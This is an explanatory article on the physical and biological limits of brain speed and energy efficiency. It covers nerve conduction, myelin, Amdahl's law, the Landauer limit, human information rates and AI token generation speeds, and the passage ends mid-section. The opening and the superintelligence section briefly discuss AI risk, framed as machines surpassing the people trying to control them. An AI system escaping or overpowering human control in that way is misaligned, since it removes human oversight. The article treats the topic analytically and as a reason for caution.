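# Whether minds can be made faster or more energy-efficient than the human brain

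## What would it mean for a brain to be faster or more efficient?

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a bright LED bulb. Its signals travel along nerve fibres at up to about 100 metres a second. Whether any mind could work faster or use less energy is a question of biology, physics and computer engineering.

How much room there is to improve on the human brain matters to estimates of AI risk because it affects how far, and how quickly, machines could surpass the people trying to control them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, since computers don't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts as brains do. Carlsmith also argues that people should be extremely cautious about building agents much more intelligent than themselves.

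### Neurons, spikes and myelin

A neuron is a nerve cell that takes in signals from other cells. When these signals add up to enough, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long thin fibre called the axon. The pulse comes from charged atoms, such as sodium and potassium, crossing the cell's membrane through tiny protein valves called ion channels. The axon branches at its far end, and the tips of the branches meet other neurons at contact points called synapses. There the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that raises their conduction velocity, the speed at which a signal travels along the fibre. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and that no neuron fires more than some hundreds of times a second.

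### Power, energy and FLOP/s

Power is the rate at which energy is used. One watt is one joule per second, so a brain that draws 20 watts uses 20 watt-hours, or 72,000 joules, in an hour. Over a day it uses 480 watt-hours, about 410 food calories. The energy a task takes depends on both the power drawn and the time needed to finish. A machine that draws 1,000 watts uses fifty times as much power as a brain, but if it does in 36 seconds what takes a person an hour, it uses 10 watt-hours and the person's brain uses 20.

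The usual measure of computer speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Dividing FLOP/s by watts gives operations per joule, a measure of energy efficiency.

A FLOP/s figure for a brain is an estimate of what a computer would need to match it, since neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. The estimate depends on what is counted. A common choice is the synaptic operation, the effect of one spike arriving at one synapse, which researchers often treat as one multiplication and one addition. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) cites an upper figure of about 10¹⁷ operations a second from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Assuming that 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses each receive 200 spikes every second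 gives the same number. No brain sustains that rate at every synapse, so the figure is a ceiling, and the real total could be several orders of magnitude lower.

### Signals, tasks, energy and ability

People who ask whether a brain could be better usually mean one of four things: how fast its signals travel, how soon it finishes a task, how much energy the task takes, or how capable the mind is. A brain could improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

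The signal delay between two parts of a brain depends on distance as well as conduction velocity, so a signal can cross a small brain with slow fibres sooner than a large one with fast fibres. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a signal takes more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. The elephant therefore reacts more slowly and has to plan its steps further ahead, although the bee is not considered the more capable animal.

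How soon a brain finishes a task depends on signal delay, on how many steps have to happen one after another, and on how many can happen at the same time. Engineers distinguish latency (the time to finish one job) from throughput (the number of jobs finished per hour), and "fast" can refer to either. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's work, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would, but they could look up ten different facts in the time one person takes to look up one.

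Energy per task is power multiplied by time. Finishing sooner saves energy if the power stays the same, but it rarely does, because running faster tends to take more power. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling the width of an axon doubles the energy it uses but makes its pulses only about 40 percent faster. A brain rebuilt with thicker axons would be faster but might well use more energy per task.

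Ability is the hardest of the four to define. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) describes two programs that give identical answers to identical inputs, one sooner than the other. Whether the faster program is more intelligent depends on its surroundings and its task. If the outside world keeps its own pace, the faster program has more time to reason before each decision and could use that time to decide better. If the world speeds up with it, it gains no extra time. Some tasks also limit how much extra time can help. Two players of perfect chess can differ in how long they take, but not in the quality of their moves.

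### Amdahl's law

There is a simple formula for how much a whole task gains when only part of it gets faster. It takes its name from the computer scientist Gene Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, who made the case for single fast processors over machines built from many. If a share p of the time goes on the part that speeds up, and that part becomes s times faster, then

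overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s grows, the result never passes 1/(1 − p).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that signals travelling along axons take up a fifth of the time a brain spends on some problem. Making the axons 20 times faster would make the brain only 1.235 times faster at the problem, and infinitely fast axons would make it only 1.25 times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses the same numbers for chip design, with an AI model that speeds up the writing of candidate designs but nothing else. It cautions that, in brains as in chip design, if the other stages speed up too, the share of time taken by the accelerated step changes and the maximum speedup rises.

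The same law limits how much a faster mind can speed up work in the physical world. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list the real-time pace of the physical world among the limits on any superintelligence. Faster thinking does not shorten an experiment that nobody can simulate well enough. If thinking takes nine-tenths of a research project's time and waiting for cells to grow takes the rest, a mind that thinks a million times faster can finish the project at most ten times faster.

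Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, contrasts it with John Gustafson's 1988 point that extra workers can take on more problems in the same time, even when they cannot finish any single problem sooner. Amdahl's law matters more when one long chain of reasoning holds up the work, and Gustafson's point matters more when there are many separate jobs to do.

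### The Landauer limit

Physics also sets a floor under the energy cost of handling information. Suppose a memory cell might hold a 0 or a 1, each equally likely, and a device resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy (roughly, the uncertainty about its state) has fallen by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must take up at least as much, in the form of heat. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) sets out the argument in this form, which gives

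heat released per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is the Boltzmann constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum heat is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the limit in 1961. Physicists widely accept the result, though a few philosophers of physics think the derivation is circular.

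Landauer's limit has experimental support. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, trapped a single microscopic particle in a potential with two wells, so that its position stored one bit. They erased the bit by driving the particle into a chosen well and measured the heat this gave off. As they made the erasure slower, the average heat fell and levelled off at Landauer's limit. Faster erasure gives off more heat, so a device can approach the limit only by working slowly.

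The limit applies only to erasing information, so in principle it does not apply to a computation that never discards any, meaning one whose input can always be recovered from its output. The limit is also per bit. It can't be used to calculate the minimum energy of a synaptic operation, let alone a thought, until somebody works out how many bits the operation erases, and most of the disagreement is about that number.

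### Three claims about optimality

A local optimum is a design that no small change improves, although a very different design may be better. A walker on a hilltop in fog is at one: every step leads down, and the walker learns nothing about the mountain across the valley. When someone says that evolution has made the brain about as good as it can be, they could mean any of these:

1. No small change to the human brain would help.
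2. No biological brain could do better.
3. No physical device could do better.

Each claim is a good deal stronger than the one before it, and evidence for the mildest of them does not establish the others.

Evidence that small changes don't help comes mostly from trade-offs. "If you want to improve one thing, you screw up something else," the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski told Scientific American. He has studied the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the brain's two halves. A growing brain could thicken these axons and add more of them to keep the halves well connected and the signals between them fast. But the bundle would then swell and push the halves apart, and the extra distance would cancel the gain.

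That does not rule out a better biological brain, because evolution can only modify parts that have existed for half a billion years. Even with those parts, different layouts give very different results. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues found that when brain mass doubles from one rodent species to another, the number of neurons rises by only about 60 percent, because the neurons get bigger. In primates the neurons stay small, and from the marmoset to the owl monkey a doubling of mass roughly doubles their number. A brain built on the rodent pattern would have to weigh 45 kilograms to hold as many neurons as a human brain. Someone who had studied only rodents, and had found every small change to their brains harmful, might have wrongly concluded that a brain with so many neurons was impossible, because they would not have considered other layouts.

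A limit on biological brains would not be a limit on machines, because arguments about brains rely on the properties of neurons, ion channels and skulls, which chips don't have. Chips have other problems, including heat. Only limits that hold for all matter can support the claim that no device could do better. Genewein and colleagues name several, including the speed of light and the Landauer limit, but still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems working together are counted. Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist, has calculated that the thinnest axons are close to the smallest workable size. He nevertheless doubts that there is a hard limit on what even biological brains can do, and expects diminishing returns, with each further improvement taking more resources than the last.

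All three claims also need to specify a measure, because a brain could be at the physical limit for energy efficiency but far from the limit for speed. Even if no machine could ever use less energy per task than the brain, a machine that matched it could think a thousand times faster by drawing 20 kilowatts, about as much as eight electric ovens, provided its parts could run that fast. This is relevant to Jacob Cannell's argument about AI takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it), which relies on the brain being close to a limit on energy efficiency.

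### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by Trazzi and Yampolskiy, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass a human one. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group or individual across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly in the way humans are smarter than other animals.

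The speed form is about how soon tasks get done, and the quality form is about ability. The collective form is harder to place. It does best on work that divides into parts, but dividing the work requires communication between members, which a single fast mind avoids. The post *Superintelligence 5* infers from this that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well. It then considers the objection that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, and replies that one fast mind could try the different approaches in turn. That seems right for approaches the mind already has or has time to learn.

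Bostrom also thinks that any of the three could eventually produce the other two, since a capable enough group or a fast enough thinker could design a smarter successor. If so, a limit that blocked only one of them, such as a cap on how fast a single mind can run, would delay the others but not rule them out.

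## How fast are nerve signals, and how do they compare with electronics?

The fastest nerve fibres in the human body carry signals at 100 to 120 metres a second, about the top speed of a racing car. Most of them run between the spinal cord and the muscles or skin. The fibres that link one part of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) to another are much slower, largely because fast fibres have to be thick and the skull has little room for them.

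### How a spike travels

At rest, the inside of an axon is at a slightly negative voltage compared with the outside. A spike usually starts at a stretch of axon near the cell body. According to *Mechanisms of sodium channel clustering and its influence on axonal impulse conduction*, this stretch has the highest density of the sodium channels that open most readily. When the voltage there rises far enough, the channels open and positively charged sodium ions rush in, which raises the voltage further. Some of the charge spreads along the inside of the axon and raises the voltage of the next stretch of membrane until its channels open too. The spike travels down the axon this way without any single ion making the whole trip. Castelvecchi, in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, compares this to falling dominoes. Behind the spike, the sodium channels shut and cannot reopen for about a millisecond, which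 stops the spike from turning back.

The speed depends on how quickly each stretch of membrane charges up. The membrane stores charge, so ions have to fill it before the voltage changes, and the fluid inside the axon resists their flow. A wider axon has more fluid for the charge to flow through, so its internal resistance falls with the square of the diameter d. But it also has more membrane, through which charge leaks out, and the membrane's resistance falls in proportion to d. The distance that a voltage change spreads before it fades depends on the ratio of the two:

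spread distance ∝ √(membrane resistance / internal resistance) ∝ √(d²/d) = √d

The time that the membrane takes to charge does not depend on the diameter. A spike covers roughly one spread distance per charging time, so its speed also rises with √d, and a bare axon has to be four times as wide to be twice as fast. The squid's giant axon is about half a millimetre across, hundreds of times wider than a typical axon in the brain, and *A computational study of the impact of inhomogeneous internodal lengths* puts its conduction velocity at only about 22 metres a second. (For the very finest bare axons the square-root rule is less secure. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons* cites evidence that their speed rises in proportion to diameter.)

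Myelin covers the axon in segments, separated by short gaps called nodes of Ranvier, where sodium channels cluster. The membrane under the myelin stores much less charge and leaks less of it, so the voltage change passes quickly to the next node, which fires and restores the signal to full strength. The signal's speed is the distance between nodes divided by the time the next node takes to fire, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*. Segment length increases roughly in proportion to fibre diameter, while the time per node changes little, so speed also increases roughly in proportion to diameter. According to *Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons*, speed is not quite proportional to diameter in thin fibres, because the nodes don't shrink in proportion to the rest of the fibre.

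*PyPNS*, a paper on simulating nerves in software, gives rules of thumb for both kinds of axon, with v in metres a second and d in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre):

with myelin: v ≈ 5d

without myelin: v ≈ 2√d

These are rough, and the second overestimates the speed of the squid's axon by a factor of two, but they show how much space myelin saves. A myelinated fibre 4.4 micrometres wide would match the squid's 22 metres a second, and about 13,000 such fibres would fit into the cross-section of one squid giant axon.

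Balasubramanian's figure that doubling an axon's width makes its pulses only about 40 percent faster applies to bare axons, where speed rises with the square root of width (√2 is about 1.41). Doubling the width of a myelinated fibre roughly doubles its speed.

### Speeds inside the human cortex

Neurologists sometimes lay electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain before epilepsy surgery, which lets researchers time signals directly. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from 74 such patients aged 4 to 51. A brief pulse of current stimulated one spot on the cortex, and the researchers timed the first negative peak in the response at other spots. In adults, signals travelled at about 3 to 6 metres a second along the long fibres that join distant regions, and at about 2 to 3 metres a second along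 the short U-shaped fibres that join neighbouring folds. Typical delays were 20 to 30 milliseconds for both kinds of fibre. In children, signals travelled about half as fast along the long fibres.

These figures understate the speed of the fibres, because the peak comes only after the signal has crossed a synapse and the receiving cells have responded. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* comes closer to measuring travel time alone. It plots the start time of each response against the distance between the electrodes. The slope of the line gives a speed of about 13 metres a second, with a delay of about 8 milliseconds at zero distance. A signal crossing ten centimetres of brain would therefore spend about half its time travelling. Distance accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in timing, so the speed is a loose estimate.

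Either way, these connections carry signals at about a tenth or a twentieth of the speed of the fastest nerves. Thin bare axons in the cortex are slower still, at about 0.2 metres a second according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*. At that speed a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel one millimetre, which is tolerable only between neurons that are close together.

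### The cost of thicker fibres

If thicker myelinated fibres carry signals faster, an obvious way to make a faster brain is to thicken them all. Doubling the signals' speed means doubling the fibres' width, which quadruples their cross-sectional area.

A rough calculation shows what happens next. Suppose that myelinated fibres fill half the brain and that the other half keeps its volume. If the fibres kept their length, the brain would grow to 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 times its old volume. But in a bigger brain the fibres have further to go, and longer fibres take up still more room. If every distance grows by a factor L, then

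L³ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 × L

which gives L ≈ 1.53. The brain ends up about three and a half times as large and weighs around 5 kilograms. Signals travel twice as fast along paths 53 percent longer, so delays fall by only 24 percent.

Thickening the fibres further shortens the delay very little. For fibres k times as wide, the 4 in the equation becomes k². On these assumptions, the delay (L/k of what it was) never falls below √0.5, or 71 percent, of its original value, however thick the fibres are. A real brain would not swell evenly, and the share taken up by fibres is a round number, but the result agrees with Karbowski's point that a thicker corpus callosum would push the halves of the brain apart and cancel the benefit.

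The human brain seems to have evolved a few thick, fast axons among many thin, slow ones. Its axons range from 0.16 to 9 micrometres in diameter, van Blooijs and colleagues note, and the skull has room for only a small number of the large ones. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a proposal by the neuroscientists György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer that these few thick axons offset the longer distances in larger brains. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their electrical rhythms have kept nearly the same frequencies. Buzsáki suspects that the speed of muscle explains this. The proteins that make muscle contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within similar windows of time, whatever the brain's size. If he is right, a brain that ran much faster than its muscles would have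 had little evolutionary advantage, and the brain's speed is poor evidence of how fast neurons could be.

Shrinking the brain would shorten its delays too, but the axons can't get much thinner. Ion channels sometimes open at random, and in a thin enough axon a single opening can set off a spike. Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres.

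The giant axon of *Penaeus* shrimps conducts signals at up to about 210 metres a second, nearly twice the speed of the fastest human nerves, according to *Saltatory Conduction along Myelinated Axons Involves a Periaxonal Nanocircuit*. Myelin probably evolved four separate times, and the shrimp's version has an unusually wide space under the sheath, about 100 micrometres, filled with a gel that conducts electricity well. Mammals have a much narrower space, which slows the signal but helps the myelin supply the axon with fuel.

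Living tissue can therefore carry signals faster than 120 metres a second. But the shrimp's axon takes up too much room to be a model for a faster brain. A fibre 100 micrometres wide has 25 times the cross-sectional area of a 20-micrometre one, which by the rule of thumb would carry signals at 100 metres a second. An animal has room for a few such wide fibres for emergency escapes, but a brain could not use them for billions of connections.

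### Where the time goes in a simple reaction

Synapses, where one neuron releases a chemical that acts on the next, usually add about a millisecond to a signal's travel time. In a millisecond, a signal in a typical long fibre of the cortex travels between several millimetres and about a centimetre.

The receiving neuron then has to gather enough input to fire. Incoming charge leaks away from its membrane over roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds, so inputs have to arrive fairly close together to add up. Firing rates also limit speed. A spike and the recovery after it take a millisecond or more, so even the fastest neurons can fire only about 1,000 times a second, and most reach no more than a few hundred. A cell firing 50 times a second sends a spike every 20 milliseconds, so another cell that needed three of those spikes would wait 40 milliseconds between the first and the last. Brains can avoid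 much of this waiting by having many cells send signals at once.

Suppose a person feels a tap on one leg and pushes down with the other foot as soon as possible, and the whole reaction takes 200 milliseconds, which is typical for a simple reaction. *Evidence for a Supraspinal Contribution to the Human Crossed Reflex Response* measured the travel times to and from the brain by stimulating a nerve in the leg and timing the response at the cortex, then stimulating the motor cortex magnetically and timing the response in the calf muscle.

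| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Leg to cortex | about 30 ms |
| Motor cortex to calf muscle | about 29 ms |
| Everything else: detecting the tap, starting the movement, contracting the muscle | about 141 ms |
| Whole reaction | 200 ms |

Even if all 59 milliseconds on the way in and out were travel time (some of it is synaptic delay), doubling the conduction velocity of those nerves would cut the reaction to about 170 milliseconds, and infinitely fast nerves would cut it to 141. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup is therefore 1.42 times. A reaction with the hand would gain less, because signals from the hand reach the cortex in only about 20 milliseconds.

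Signals travelling between regions of the cortex take up some of the remaining 141 milliseconds, but probably not most of it. The same study estimates that the quickest possible route through the brain, the kind a reflex would use, adds only 3 to 10 milliseconds. A voluntary reaction takes much longer because the brain has to establish that something has happened and then begin a response.

In a 1952 experiment, the psychologist William Hick had people respond to between two and ten lamps, each with its own key, and found that their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. (*Interactive Inference* (2025) gives the usual form of Hick's law, with time proportional to log₂(n + 1) for n alternatives.) *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in experiments of this kind at about 5 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice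 between two equally likely options. At that rate, doubling the number of lamps adds about 200 milliseconds. The extra time must come from choosing rather than from signals travelling to and from the brain, because the nerves from eye to hand are just as long with eight lamps as with four.

### Clock speeds, light and the size of a brain

Electronic parts are millions of times faster than neurons. A 3-gigahertz processor ticks 3 billion times a second, while a fast neuron spikes 200 to 1,000 times a second, so the processor ticks 3 to 15 million times for each spike. The gap in signal speed is similar. Signals in computers travel at around 10⁸ metres a second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020). Light in an optical fibre travels at about 2 × 10⁸ metres a second, which is 1.7 million times as fast as signals in the fastest human nerve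 and about 40 million times as fast as those in a cortical connection that carries signals at 5 metres a second.

Comparing rates somewhat overstates the computer's advantage, because one neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires, whereas a single circuit in a processor does one small step of arithmetic per tick. Distance also slows computers. Light in a fibre travels less than 7 centimetres during one tick at 3 gigahertz, so messages take many ticks to cross a large machine.

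In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses signal speed to work out how large a brain can be. Suppose that a signal has to get from any part of the brain to any other and back within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second it covers 1.2 metres in that time, so no two parts can be more than 0.6 metres apart. The largest ball that meets this condition has a volume of

(π/6) × 0.6³ ≈ 0.11 cubic metres

or 110 litres, roughly 80 times the volume of a human brain. With light in fibre, the same 10 milliseconds would allow a ball 1,000 kilometres across, slightly wider than the dwarf planet Ceres.

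Bostrom's arithmetic is right, but 120 metres a second is far too fast for the brain's own wiring, so he understates the difference between biology and electronics. At 13 metres a second, the largest ball that a signal could cross and recross in 10 milliseconds is about 6.5 centimetres across. At 5 metres a second, it is 2.5 centimetres across. Human brains are much bigger, and they work because they tolerate longer delays. A signal between two regions typically takes 20 to 30 milliseconds each way, so a round trip takes 40 to 60.

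A machine could also use fast signals to think faster instead of growing larger. If every part of a mind ran a million times faster, its 10-millisecond signal round trip would have to shrink to 10 nanoseconds. Light in fibre could make a round trip across a ball one metre wide in that time. Considering only signal speed and ignoring energy needs, a mind the size of a large desk could therefore think a million times faster than a human, while one the size of a dwarf planet could think at a human pace.

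### Does thought run at ten bits a second?

Zheng and Meister argue that human behaviour is extraordinarily slow for the hardware behind it. They estimate how much information people's actions carry when people work as fast as they can. A typist copying a text at 120 words a minute, with five letters a word, types 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist manages about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which corresponds to 10 bits because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰.

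More formally, the information rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

per second, where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do next and H(A|C) is whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Striking a key a little harder doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. A person who makes no mistakes leaves no uncertainty of the second kind.

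Other tasks give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A record-holder took in one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Memorising a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds takes about 18 bits a second. The highest figures in Zheng and Meister's survey are about 30 to 50 bits a second, for speech, reading and recognising objects, so the estimate of ten is accurate only to within a factor of about five. They compare these rates with that of the eye, whose light-sensitive cells can transmit over a billion bits a second, about 100 million times as much as the person uses. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at about 2 bits a spike, transmits about as much as the whole person's behaviour.

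They do not know what causes the bottleneck, but they doubt that it is poor hardware or slow fingers. People who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into one square millimetre of cortex. Notably, people do one thing at a time. Someone given two tasks at once has to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would look smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel.

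Critics have mostly objected to what the figure leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it ignores the unconscious control of standing and walking. He nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to his university's summary of the interview, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Angle estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that keeping one's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. Angle's company, Paradromics, is developing a brain interface that would be less appealing if people had only 10 bits a second to send, but the objection is still reasonable.

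Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but their answer is about learning. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes need to absorb only about 2 bits to adjust to a world where most lines are upright. That doesn't tell us how much information it takes to keep one's balance, so Sauerbrei's objection stands, but it doesn't remove the puzzle. Even if behaviour ran at 465 bits a second, the eye would still take in about 2 million times as much.

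Jiang's doubt is that the measure counts a complicated movement as a single choice. A skilled solver decides to turn one face of a Rubik's cube, and the fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch then carry out the movement. On this view, people set themselves new goals at roughly 10 bits a second. Nobody has measured whether people form plans or meanings faster than that without expressing them in movement or speech, and Jiang treats this as an open question.

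Bits per second is also a poor measure of how much thinking goes into each choice. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing one of 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A player whose brain ran ten times as fast could use the same ten minutes to look further ahead and find a better move, but the rate would be the same.

The figure does count against the hope of speeding up thought by improving one part of the brain. If people think slowly because they take one step at a time, and each step includes synaptic delays and the gathering of evidence as well as signal travel, then faster axons would shorten only a fraction of each step. Some evidence suggests they would still help. Scientific American reports that Edward Bullmore and colleagues estimated how quickly signals passed between brain areas in 29 healthy people, and that those with the quickest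 and most direct communication had the best working memory. The sample was small, however, and the finding is only a correlation.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, went further and told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. That could be true of implants and faster fibres, which leave most of the process unchanged. But a machine that carried out every step of human thought 1,000 times faster would make each choice in a thousandth of the time, so 10 bits a second would become 10,000, whatever the cause of the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister don't think their limit applies to machines either. They point out that programs have had to play the computer game StarCraft against people at an artificially reduced rate of actions, and they expect roads to be redesigned one day for machine drivers that think at thousands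 of bits a second.

### How fast AI models write

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, puts ordinary conversation at about 200 words a minute and two tokens a word, or just under 7 tokens a second.

A model's speed depends heavily on how fast its chip can read memory. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, reads its main memory at up to 3.3 trillion bytes a second. A model with 10 billion weights (the numbers set during training) takes up 10 billion bytes if each weight is stored in one byte. In an ordinary model, the chip has to read nearly all the weights for every new token. That takes at least 3 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 330 tokens a second, some 50 times the pace of speech. Larger models have to spread their weights over several chips, and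 methods that predict several tokens ahead can exceed this limit. By 2025, large commercial models commonly generated tens to a few hundred tokens a second for each user, and some chips that keep the weights in faster memory next to the processor had passed 1,000.

This is a much smaller advantage than clock speeds suggest. At 2 gigahertz, a chip goes through 6 million clock cycles in the 3 milliseconds it takes to produce one token. It spends much of that time moving weights from memory to the circuits that use them, whereas a synapse in a brain both stores a weight and applies it. Companies get more use out of each reading of the weights by batching many users' requests together. This lowers the energy per token, but in Olin-Ammentorp's data, larger batches also lengthen each user's wait between tokens.

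By Zheng and Meister's method, 330 tokens a second is about 800 bits a second, or about 80 times a typist's rate. Tokens are units of text, so this compares writing speed and doesn't show that the model thinks 80 times as fast as a person. An ordinary model does about the same amount of computation to produce the word "the" as to produce the final digit of a difficult sum, and it may write thousands of tokens to work through a puzzle that a person solves at a glance. People also do a good deal of thinking without words, and Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that comparing models and people by words assumes that thought depends on language.

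A fairer test is how long a person and a model each take to finish the same task to the same standard. If a model writes a ten-page proof in a minute and a mathematician needs a week, the model is faster only if its proof is correct. If the model needs a thousand attempts to produce a correct proof, the time for all of them counts, as does the time spent finding the correct one.

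## Could changes in myelin make a brain think faster?

Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but the skull has little room for them. Myelin can change a fibre's conduction speed without changing its width, and the brain keeps making and altering myelin throughout adulthood, a process called myelin plasticity. A treatment that enhanced this process might make a brain faster, but probably not by much. Perfecting the myelin on fibres that already have it would probably speed up a typical mental task by less than 5 percent.

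### How activity changes myelin

Cells called oligodendrocytes make the brain's myelin. In the mouse cortex, each one wraps about 45 segments of axon. New oligodendrocytes develop from precursor cells, which keep dividing throughout a mouse's life and make up about 5 percent of the cells in an adult's brain and spinal cord. According to *Oligodendrogenesis in Evolution, Development and Adulthood*, axons form synapses with these precursors, so the precursors seem able to detect which axons are active. When axons fire, the precursors become more likely to divide and mature, and the resulting oligodendrocytes tend to wrap the active axons.

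Gibson and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal activity promotes oligodendrogenesis and adaptive myelination in the mammalian brain*, tested whether firing alone can start this process. They gave mice a light-sensitive protein in neurons of the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and used light to make those neurons fire while the mice were awake. Precursors began dividing about three hours later, according to *Intrinsic organization of the corpus callosum*. Four weeks later, the mice had thicker myelin in the stimulated circuit and swung the corresponding forelimb faster. When the researchers prevented precursors from maturing, the movement did not improve. The faster swing doesn't prove that signals traveled faster, because stronger or better-timed commands to the limb could also explain it.

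Mitew and colleagues (2018) stimulated only some of the axons in a region. Those axons were more likely than their unstimulated neighbours to gain myelin, and their myelin was thicker. Axons whose activity the researchers had reduced gained less myelin. So activity affects myelin on individual axons, not just in the tissue around them.

New myelin forms slowly. Pan (2020), in *Preservation of a remote fear memory requires new myelin formation*, labelled dividing cells in the mouse cortex and found almost no mature, myelin-making oligodendrocytes among them after a week, but clearly more after 30 days.

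### The best thickness for a fibre of a given width

If a fibre's outer width is fixed, thicker myelin leaves less room for the axon inside it. Anatomists describe this balance with the g-ratio, the axon's diameter divided by the whole fibre's diameter. An axon with no myelin has a g-ratio of 1.

The best g-ratio follows from the same reasoning that gives the speed of a bare axon, with the resistance of the myelin in place of the membrane's. The internal resistance is proportional to 1/g², and the resistance of the myelin to ln(1/g). Thicker myelin also stores less charge, and this exactly offsets its higher resistance, so the time it takes to charge does not depend on g. That leaves

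speed ∝ g √ln(1/g)

which is highest when ln(1/g) = ½, or g ≈ 0.61.

Fibres in the mammalian brain typically have g-ratios of about 0.7 to 0.8. By the formula, a fibre at 0.7 has 97 percent of the best possible speed for its width, and a fibre at 0.8 has 88 percent. Myelin of the ideal thickness would make these fibres only about 3 to 13 percent faster. These figures are rough because the formula ignores the nodes, but speed varies fairly little with g-ratio near the optimum, so evolution has left little to gain from changing the myelin's thickness.

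Gibson and colleagues point out that small changes in myelin thickness can make a substantial difference to speed. This is true if the axon keeps its width and the fibre grows outwards. Making the myelin a third thicker, which lowers the g-ratio from 0.8 to 0.75, then makes the signal 14 percent faster and the fibre's cross-section 14 percent larger. Widening the axon and its myelin together would increase the cross-section by 29 percent for the same gain in speed.

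Longer myelin segments can also speed up a signal, because it is delayed at fewer nodes (the gaps between segments). But if a segment is too long, the next node fires late or not at all. Node width involves a similar trade-off. A wider node can hold more sodium channels, but it also exposes more membrane, which takes longer to charge.

Adding myelin to bare axons could increase speed much more. As a rule of thumb, a bare axon one micrometre wide carries signals at about 2 metres a second, and a myelinated axon of the same width at about 5. Many axons could benefit, since most of those in the cortex and corpus callosum of an adult mouse have incomplete myelin or none.

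### Mice that cannot make new myelin

Researchers can delete the gene *Myrf* from the precursor cells of adult mice. The precursors then fail to become oligodendrocytes, but existing myelin stays intact. If new myelin affects what a brain can do, these mice should perform worse on some tasks.

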